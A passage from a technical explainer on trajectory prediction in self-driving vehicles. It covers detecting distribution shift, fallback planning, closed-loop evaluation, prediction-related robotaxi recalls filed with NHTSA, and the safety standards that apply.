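Here f is the distribution of errors in familiar traffic and g the distribution expected after a shift. Suppose the errors average 1 m before the shift and 1.5 m after it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m in both cases. Each error e then adds 2e − 2.5 to the total, so an error of 1 m subtracts 0.5 and an error of 1.5 m adds 0.5. An alarm set to sound at a total of 5 therefore sounds about ten errors after the shift. A single error of 3 m adds 3.5, which is not enough to trigger the alarm, and seven errors of 1 m bring the total back to zero.

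Detecting unfamiliar situations is difficult because ordinary prediction errors also change with the surroundings. Guo and Su describe a drive from a busy city centre to an airport, with large errors in the city and small ones on the motorway. Their 2025 method uses each error to estimate whether the predictor is in a low-error or high-error mode, then applies the error distribution and alarm threshold for that mode. In simulations where each mode tended to persist, this reduced the average detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps. When the mode never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 to 11.8 steps.

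At two steps a second, a delay of 11.2 steps is 5.6 seconds, and the same simulation had a false alarm about every 19 minutes. The vehicle must also wait to see each predicted outcome, so with a six-second horizon the total delay is nearly 12 seconds. These figures assume that the monitor knows how errors are distributed after the shift. In another test, the delay was 8.2 steps with that knowledge and 12.4 without it.

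Guo and Su's newer method, from 2026, does not require knowing g. It compares blocks of recent errors with errors from familiar data and adds up the differences. It uses pairs of consecutive errors because the order of errors can change even when their average does not. For example, errors of 1, 3, 1 and 3 m have the same average as errors of 1, 1, 3 and 3 m, but the first sequence switches between small and large errors more often. The table compares three methods.

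| AUROC | NGSIM (motorway) | nuScenes | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| CUSUM with two modes | 88% | 82% | 77% |
| Pairs of errors | 93% | 89% | 84% |

The methods in the last two rows should do better than feature density because they use the outcome. Even so, the best method had false-positive rates of 24–39% when it was set to catch 95% of shifts. The 2025 tests also used artificial shifts, made by altering the observed tracks from a known moment on to mislead the predictor. This raised the predictor's average error on NGSIM by 27–30%. A gradual change, such as the onset of rain, may take longer to detect.

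Best-of-six distance errors ignore the predicted probabilities, so the vehicle should also compare the number of turns it predicted with the number it observed. If it gives each of 20 slowing cars a 31% chance of turning, and that probability is correct, it should see about six turns, with only about a 2% chance of seeing 11 or more. If the true share is 73%, the chance of seeing 11 or more is about 97%. Twenty completed paths can therefore reveal a large base-rate error, provided that the vehicle doesn't lose sight of turning cars more often than others.

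### Slowing down or asking for help

Malinin and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could drive more cautiously or ask a remote operator for help when its predictions are uncertain. Slowing down gives it more time to react whatever other road users do, and the braking distance from 10 m/s is less than half that from 15 m/s.

The false alarms limit how strong the response can be. If the vehicle scores 360 ten-second scenes an hour, the alarm in the earlier example sounds about 19 times an hour, and about 18 of those alarms are false. If a remote operator spent 30 seconds on each alarm, one operator could handle at most six vehicles. A vehicle that braked hard every three minutes for no visible reason would also surprise the drivers behind it. The vehicle can leave a slightly larger gap after a weak alarm, but it needs stronger evidence, such as a high score that persists over many scenes, before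 it stops or calls for help.

### Switching to a simple motion model

A vehicle can also replace the network's prediction with one from a simpler model. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li et al., 2024) combines MTR with a model that assumes constant velocity, and uses a router to choose between their predictions. During training, the router receives both predictions for the same case and learns to give a higher score to the one closer to the true path. Because the router trains alongside MTR, its training data also include the poor predictions that MTR makes early on.

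The table gives minADE in metres when the training and test datasets differ. For comparison, the first row shows MTR trained on the test dataset's own training data.

| Prediction | Waymo to Argoverse | Argoverse to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR with local training | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| MTR | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Switching by ensemble disagreement | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Switching by the trained router | 3.05 | 4.41 |

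The router did better than either model alone in both directions. Switching based on disagreement among three MTR networks did worse than always using the better of the two models. On familiar data, the router made predictions slightly worse overall because it sometimes rejected a good MTR prediction.

MTR makes surprisingly large errors when it is trained on Waymo data and tested on Argoverse 2. Li and colleagues report a minFDE of 12.88 m, whereas Feng and colleagues report a brier-minFDE of 3.63 after converting the datasets to a common format. The two tests differ in other ways, but some of the larger error may come from differences in data format. If so, a constant-velocity model would rarely be a better choice in a new city than a predictor trained and tested on consistently formatted data.

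The simple model also cannot represent a choice between actions. For the car that slows near the side street, it predicts a straight path at the current speed, which is cautious if the self-driving vehicle is waiting to pull out. For a pedestrian who is walking along the kerb and may step into the road, it predicts only that they will continue along the kerb. A fallback prediction therefore needs a region around it wide enough to cover the other paths a road user might take.

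Wang and colleagues' survey describes a less abrupt alternative, in which a learned model and a rule-based planner each output predictions with an estimate of the supporting evidence. In unfamiliar scenes, the learned model's estimate should be low, which gives the rule-based planner more influence. This still depends on the learned model detecting that the scene is unfamiliar.

### Planning for the worst model

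An older approach leaves the networks unchanged and changes how the vehicle uses them. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble of networks to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given plan. Their method, robust imitative planning, scores each plan by either the average or the lowest of the networks' log-likelihoods, then chooses the plan with the highest score.

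| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | −1 | −1 | −9 | **−3.7** | −9 |
| Slow down | −4 | −5 | −4 | −4.3 | **−5** |

Keeping going scores better on average, although one network scores that plan as very unlike an expert's. Under the worst-case rule, slowing down scores better. The variance of the three values also serves as an alarm score, which is 14.2 for keeping going and 0.2 for slowing down.

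Filos and colleagues introduced CARNOVEL, a set of simulated driving tasks, to test this. They trained the networks in one simulated town, then tested them on roundabouts, hills and unusual turns that were absent from training. With the worst-case rule, the vehicle completed 42% of the roundabout runs without an infraction, compared with 20% for a single network of the same type. The success rate rose from 70% to 88% on hills and from 74% to 87% on unusual turns. Filos and colleagues also recorded the variance four seconds before 50 crashes and found it a useful warning sign.

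That warning did not work on the real recordings in Shifts, where baselines using variants of robust imitative planning gave uncertainty scores no better than guessing. A roundabout differs much more from the roads in the simulated training town than most streets in Ann Arbor differ from those in Moscow, so agreement between networks is weak evidence that a scene is familiar.

In a further version, the vehicle requested a demonstration from an expert driver whenever the variance exceeded a threshold, then trained on that demonstration. More demonstrations improved its success rate on the hardest tasks. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that this version can forget what it learned earlier and needs many examples.

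### Logging scenes for retraining

An alarm that is too unreliable to control the brakes can still make data collection much more efficient. A false alarm does little harm if the vehicle only saves the recording. In the example with 2% shifted scenes, 7% of the alarms were correct, so the saved recordings contained 3.7 times as many shifted scenes as a random sample of the same size.

The developer should also save recordings when a prediction later proves far from the actual trajectory, since these include familiar situations that the predictor handles badly. A random sample of all driving is also needed to find errors that both alarms missed and to reflect how often each situation actually occurs.

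*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* notes that detected shifts can trigger retraining of the predictor and the detector, and a revision of the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. The detector needs retraining even if its alarms worked well, because feature density and gradient scores depend on the predictor's encoder. A threshold that gave 5% false alarms with the old encoder may give a very different rate with the new one.

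## Testing whether prediction errors change the driving

Retraining a predictor on the logged scenes may reduce its error without improving how the vehicle drives. Standard accuracy tests give equally large errors the same score, even though many do not change the planner's choice and a few cause a crash. These tests also compare each prediction with a recording, but the road users in it might have behaved differently if the self-driving vehicle had driven differently.

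### A 2 m error in different directions

A self-driving vehicle travelling at 10 m/s is about to overtake a cyclist riding at 5 m/s. If the cyclist keeps riding straight, their centre will stay 2.5 m to the right of the vehicle's centre. The vehicle extends 1 m from its centre and the cyclist 0.4 m, which leaves a gap of 1.1 m. In each row of the table, the predicted position is 2 m from the true one.

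| Prediction | What the cyclist does | Vehicle's plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Rides 2 m further than predicted | Overtake | The same gap, 0.4 s later |
| Straight on | Moves 2 m to the right | Overtake | A gap of 3.1 m |
| Straight on | Moves 2 m to the left, around a parked van | Overtake | Collision |
| 2 m to the left | Rides straight on | Brake | Needless braking |

The first two errors have no effect on the plan. The third hides a reason to brake, and the fourth creates a false one. To measure the difference, a developer can compare the plan based on the prediction with the plan the vehicle would have made if it had known the true path:

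cost of the error = J(plan from the prediction) − J(plan from the true path)

J measures how bad a plan is, based on factors such as collisions, delay and hard braking, given what the cyclist actually did. The result is zero in the first two rows.

Errors in predicted probabilities also matter only when they change the plan. Suppose the planner is set to treat forcing another car to brake hard as 50 times as bad as waiting for the next gap. It should pull out of the side street only if the approaching car has more than a 98% chance of turning. If the model predicts 31% when the true chance is 73%, the vehicle waits, as it would have with the correct prediction. But if the model predicts 99% when the true chance is 95%, the vehicle pulls out when it should wait, and one time in 20 the approaching car goes straight and has to brake hard.

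### Accuracy on recordings and driving in simulation

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, compared prediction accuracy with driving performance for eight predictors, from a constant-velocity model to neural networks such as LaneGCN and HiVT. They used each predictor to drive a simulated vehicle through 50 scenarios in traffic that reacted to it. The driving score combined safety, speed and smoothness. The networks were trained on recordings from the same simulator, so differences between real and simulated traffic cannot explain the results.

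The researchers repeated the test with two planners. RVO assumes one fixed future for each road user, while DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for other people's reactions. The values below follow from the published changes in correlation, assuming that a perfect measure of error has a correlation of −1 with the driving score.

| Measure of error | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on recordings | 0.00 | +0.65 |
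| Average error on recordings, best of six paths | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| Average error while driving | −0.77 | −0.51 |

Average prediction error on recordings showed no relationship to driving performance with the RVO planner, and with the DESPOT planner the car even seemed to drive better when the predictor was less accurate. With only eight predictors, however, a correlation must have a magnitude above about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the correlations, −0.77, meets that threshold.

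Tran and colleagues attribute 77.0% of the mismatch with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT to the "dynamics gap", the difference between recorded traffic and traffic that responds to the vehicle. By the same calculation, counting the best of six paths explains 70% of the mismatch with RVO. Together the two explanations would account for 147%, so the percentages are not shares of a total. Bad driving can also cause prediction errors, because it gets the vehicle into unusual situations where prediction is harder.

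Computing time also mattered. With the simulation running in real time, constant velocity took 1 ms per prediction and scored 0.753 with DESPOT, while HiVT took 24 ms and scored 0.616. When the planner had 30 times as long to plan, constant velocity scored 0.761 and HiVT 0.753. The networks are old, but the trade-off still applies to any remedy that needs more computation. For example, an ensemble may predict rare turns better but still make the vehicle drive worse if it leaves the planner too little time.

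In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) took newer predictors trained on nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo and Shifts and tested them on 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan. One planner used only the most probable path of each road user. The other prepared separate plans for different predicted paths and delayed choosing between them. The "mini" networks are versions with 50–86% fewer parameters. The score runs from 0 to 1.

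| Predictor | MinADE on familiar data (m) | MinADE in simulation (m) | Collisions, single-path planner | Collisions, contingency planner | Score, single-path planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True paths | 0 | 0 | 12% | 2% | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.87 | 14% | 6% | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 | 0.88 | 10% | 4% | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.94 | 12% | 8% | 0.697 | 0.818 |
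| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.98 | 16% | 2% | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 | 1.07 | 14% | 8% | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.20 | 1.18 | 14% | 4% | 0.580 | 0.805 |

Even with perfect predictions, the single-path planner collided in six of the 50 scenes. Changing the planner reduced that to one, which no improvement to the predictor could have done. Among the networks, MTR-Mini gave the best driving with the contingency planner, although its predictions were less accurate than MTR's. But it had collisions in one scene and MTR in four, a difference that could easily be chance.

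Prediction error measured during the simulated drive was again more closely related to driving performance than error on familiar data. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between prediction accuracy and the contingency planner's score was about 0.60 in simulation and 0.26 on familiar data. Six networks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern agrees with the earlier study. With the contingency planner, driving stayed robust up to an average prediction error of about 1.3 m in simulation.

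The two studies differ on how much driving depends on temporal consistency, which is how little a prediction changes from one moment to the next. A single-path planner has to keep changing its plan if the most probable path keeps switching between straight on and a turn. AutoBot's predictions changed about twice as much as MTR's, and Bouzidi and colleagues think this explains AutoBot's poor driving with that planner. Tran and colleagues found only a weak relation between temporal consistency and driving performance.

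*Closing the Loop* also tests only half of the feedback between the vehicle and other road users, because the others follow their recorded paths whatever the vehicle does. This makes the predictors easier to compare, but a replayed car will drive into a vehicle that slows down where the recorded one did not.

### Prediction errors in recall reports

A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect has to file a report with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For self-driving vehicles, the remedy is usually a software update that the company has already installed. Several of these reports cite prediction as a factor in the defect.

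Two cases involve vehicles joined together. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, followed an articulated bus that had pulled out of a stop in San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car first detected both sections of the bus, and then the rear section hid the front one. The software predicted that the hidden front would keep moving and that the rear would follow it, but the bus was slowing. The car braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, in Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023).

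Cruise updated all its vehicles two days later. It argued in *Why We Do AV Recalls* that the situation was extremely rare, since its cars had driven over a million driverless miles without another such collision. But the faulty part of the software dated only from 12 January 2023, so miles driven before then don't show how rarely it fails. Replaying the scene with the front section of the bus visible would help identify the cause. If the prediction then became correct, the fault would lie in how the software tracks hidden objects, and more recordings of buses would probably not help.

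On 11 December 2023, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix came up behind a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle, partly in the next lane. The Waymo vehicle mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. Several minutes later, a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either collision, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Waymo (2024) blamed the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck and began installing a fix on 20 December.

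A towed car can move at an angle to its own wheels, but the bicycle model assumes that it can't. A predictor that made the same assumption would misplace a car towed at a 20° angle and 10 m/s by about 10 m to the side after three seconds. Waymo has not published enough to show whether its predictor made this mistake. The company could test for it by simulating the same tow at many angles. An error that appeared only at angles missing from the training data would point to distribution shift, while one that grew steadily from 0° would point to an assumption about how cars move.

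The two collisions show that an error can be both rare and systematic. Tows like this one are rare, but two vehicles encountered it and made the same mistake.

### Wrong about what a driver will do

In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph, in a 25 mph zone, in a lane for right turns and buses. The Cruise car predicted that the other car would turn right, into its path, and braked hard in the junction. The other car went straight and hit the Cruise car's rear side. Claims Journal reports two injuries. Cruise suspended such left turns, reduced its operating area, and on 6 July released an update that it said improved prediction in similar conditions.

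Cruise noted in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) that this had happened once in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. That count is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 26,000, at 95% confidence. More importantly, most of those turns involved no speeding car in the turning lane. If only ten did, the failure rate in that situation would be one in ten.

The car's speed was a reason to doubt that it would turn. At a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², a car takes a right turn with a 10 m radius at about 14 mph, so the driver would have needed to brake hard over the last 23 m or so. A network trained mostly on cars that obey the lane markings might still rely on the lane more than on the speed. To check, Cruise would have had to count the fast cars in turning lanes in its data and compare the share that turned with the predicted probability of turning.

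The fault behind Zoox's May 2025 recall closely matches the definition of a calibration error. The recall followed a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April between an empty Zoox robotaxi and a passenger car. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox reported that its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a car that creeps out of a driveway and then stops. The software predicted that such a car would enter the robotaxi's lane, and planned a path that left too little time to react if the car didn't.

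Zoox confirmed in simulation that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and had installed new software in all its vehicles by 17 April. The report does not explain the 40 mph threshold. The predictions may have been wrong only at high speed, perhaps because the training data contained few encounters at those speeds, or the vehicle may have been able to correct its plan in time at lower speeds. A reliability table for creeping cars, split by the robotaxi's speed, would distinguish between these explanations.

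Prediction errors that make a vehicle brake unnecessarily can also injure people. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles that had braked unnecessarily hard. Zoox told NHTSA that in one of these cases the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" with the motorcycle, which was riding between lanes. NHTSA investigated and found that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions involving vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. Zoox updated the software, but the chronology it gave NHTSA does not identify a training-data cause. The company could look for one by comparing predicted and recorded paths for motorcycles riding between lanes.

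### A new predictor and an old rule

A change to Waymo's predictor led to its school-bus recall. US drivers must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped correctly but drove on too early. Waymo's software had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. After a release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes classified the waiting Waymo vehicle as blocking the bus.

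According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the rule had existed before, but the behaviour appeared only with the new release. Waymo received 12 citations for it and knew of no collisions. Its update, installed in November, made staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of the way. As described, the update changes the planner's priorities but not the predictions.

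Nothing in the report indicates that the new predictor was less accurate overall, and it may have been more accurate. Running the old and new predictors with the same planner on recorded school-bus encounters would show which predictions had changed. It would make sense to look for a cause in the training data only after that comparison.

The update may not have solved the wider problem. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. Those violations may have other causes, so they don't prove that this fault came back.

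### The death in Tempe

The best-documented case is an older one, from 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would move along the road.

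The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a delay meant to prevent false alarms held back the braking for another second. The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, removed the delay, and left the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched on.

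The system had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. This was a design decision, and more recordings would not have corrected it while the software kept deleting the pedestrian's track. If the software had kept the track, even a constant-velocity model would probably have predicted that she would walk into the car's lane.

### What would show a training-data cause

None of these reports shows that imbalance or distribution shift caused the error. Several leave the cause field blank, and none describes the training data. The companies stress that the situations were rare, which is consistent with a data problem but also with a tracking fault or a bad rule.

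A developer can replay the scene with correct positions and types for every road user. If the prediction is still wrong, the developer can count comparable cases in the training data and retrain the network with more of them. A second network, retrained with the same number of extra ordinary cases, serves as a control. If only the first network improves on scenes that neither has seen, the training data were at least part of the cause.

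Many other recalls concern different parts of the system, and better forecasts of other cars would not have fixed the three described here. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo vehicles that failed to recognise motorway construction zones or gave other hazards priority. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a Zoox vehicle that drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke. Campbell (2026) reports in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* that NHTSA had recently asked companies to improve how their vehicles respond to emergencies.

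Avride's recall of August 2026 may or may not have stemmed from prediction errors. The company's test vehicles could move into an adjacent lane without yielding, and it wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that they might make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The report doesn't mention prediction, and Avride's updates restricted lane changes. Determining whether a vehicle misjudged the neighbouring cars or ignored a correct forecast would require its logged predictions for those cars.

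### Learning prediction and planning together

In an end-to-end system, one network learns to perceive, predict and plan. Training can then penalise a prediction error according to how it affects the plan, which is not possible when the predictor is trained separately. But the network still learns from recordings in which most cars go straight, and it can still rely on incidental cues, so joint training does not remove these biases. The driving policies that Jeon and colleagues tested drove worse when surrounding vehicles disappeared, and the planner that Filos and colleagues trained by imitation struggled with unfamiliar roundabouts.

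Imbalance also affects how researchers score such systems. *PLOP* (2020) gives the example of a planner that ignores traffic lights. When tested on recordings, it loses points only in the few frames where the vehicle should start to brake. Suppose a ten-minute drive recorded at ten frames a second includes five red lights, each with one second of such frames. The planner would lose points in only 50 of 6,000 frames, or less than 1%, but would run all five lights in a closed-loop test.

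Newer open-loop benchmarks score planned paths on collisions and progress as well as distance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results on one of these, NAVSIM, with those on Bench2Drive, where the system drives in a simulator. For the eight methods with complete results on both, the rank correlation between the overall scores was 0.90. NAVSIM's score for progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop driving, while its score for avoiding collisions had a correlation of only 0.45.

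That is a much better result than Tran and colleagues found for displacement error, but it comes from only eight methods. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to nearly 1 for the overall score, and from about −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions. These ranges are too wide to show that progress is the better predictor. The study's explanation is plausible, though. A very cautious system avoids collisions on NAVSIM but loses points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly or running out of time.

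*iPad* (2025) made a similar comparison within a single end-to-end design, using 20 randomly chosen stages of training for each of two versions. Progress again correlated positively with closed-loop driving, while the open-loop collision scores correlated negatively. The paper suggests that this may be because the replayed traffic, unlike real drivers, did not react to the vehicle. Comfort also correlated negatively, probably because the dangerous scenes in Bench2Drive require abrupt braking.

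Another approach is to train in closed loop, so that the network's errors affect its later inputs. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares networks trained this way with networks trained on recordings. It reports collisions and distance errors every half second up to six seconds, which shows when the vehicle begins to drift. It uses distance from the recorded path as a stand-in for progress, which can penalise a vehicle for responding correctly to traffic that differs from the recording.

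These correlations average over all manoeuvres, so they cannot show whether joint training reduces errors on rare ones. To test this, researchers would need to train an end-to-end system and a separate predictor and planner on the same recordings, then compare the two approaches in closed loop on the same subsets of the data.

### An acceptance check for a fix

A developer should write down the conditions for accepting a fix before training it. The limits in this table are examples, and the right values depend on the vehicle and the roads.

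| Test | Example of a condition | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed slices | The miss rate on the target slice falls by at least a fifth | A fast car in a turning lane |
| Out-of-distribution | The error in a city left out of training does not rise | A fix that works only in the training city |
| Calibration | Predicted and observed shares of each manoeuvre differ by at most 5 points | Overconfidence about creeping cars |
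| Closed-loop | Fewer collisions, and no more traffic violations or hard braking | A planner rule that reacts badly to new predictions |
| Common cases | The error on ordinary driving rises by at most 2% | Needless braking for a passing motorcycle |

Each slice needs a rule that doesn't use a model, such as "cars above the speed limit in a lane reserved for turning". The rules for calibration slices can use only information available to the predictor at the time of the prediction. Measuring a share of 30% to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 independent cars.

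The conditions can conflict. Training on all road users made Yao and colleagues' polynomial predictor better on Waymo data but at least 5% worse on Argoverse 2. The 2% limit would rule out that change, even though it might be right for a company about to expand. The developer should decide beforehand how much accuracy to give up in the old city for an improvement in the new one.

The closed-loop test should use the vehicle's own planner and run the old and new predictors on the same scenes, at the speed of the vehicle's computer. One run should use the true paths instead of predictions. If the vehicle still collides in that run, the planner needs improvement. Displacement error cannot replace this test, because in *SafeShift* and *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* it rose only slightly in risky scenes while the predicted collision rate rose much more.

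Fifty scenes are too few to compare collision rates. To detect a fall from 8% to 4% with 80% power, the developer needs about 550 scenes for each predictor, or somewhat fewer if both are tested on the same scenes. The scenes are worth running with both replayed and reactive traffic. Simulated drivers trained on data from the old city will behave like drivers there, so a good result with them is weak evidence that the vehicle will drive well in the new city.

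The check should continue after release. Waymo received its 12 school-bus citations within 50 days, about one every four days. If a fix had no effect, and the number of vehicles and school days stayed the same, the chance of going 13 days without a citation would be about 4%. A gap that long would therefore be evidence that the rate had fallen, though the problem could remain.

### Standards and UN rules

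ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. A predictor that gives a towed pickup the wrong path can be unsafe in this sense even if no part is broken. Developers following the standard look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, test known hazardous scenarios, provide evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low, and keep monitoring vehicles on the road. The fixed slices test known scenarios, while out-of-distribution tests and random driving samples help with unknown ones.

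ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, is more specific about data. Under it, developers derive dataset requirements from the safety requirements and check properties such as whether the data represent the conditions of use and whether the test data are independent of the training data. Counting cases by manoeuvre, road user and place would provide part of the evidence for these checks. Neither document sets a maximum minFDE or a minimum number of U-turns, so developers have to justify their own limits. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires their use.

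Manufacturers seeking approval for automated lane keeping systems must comply with UN Regulation No. 157 in countries that apply it. The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety case and test the vehicle in situations such as another car cutting in. The UN has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case, an audited safety management system and reports from vehicles in service. Under these rules, authorities judge how the whole vehicle behaves, so a lower prediction error counts only as supporting evidence. In the United States, which does not apply the UN approval system, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards and demand a recall. In the robotaxi cases above, the companies filed the recalls themselves, some after NHTSA had opened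 an investigation.
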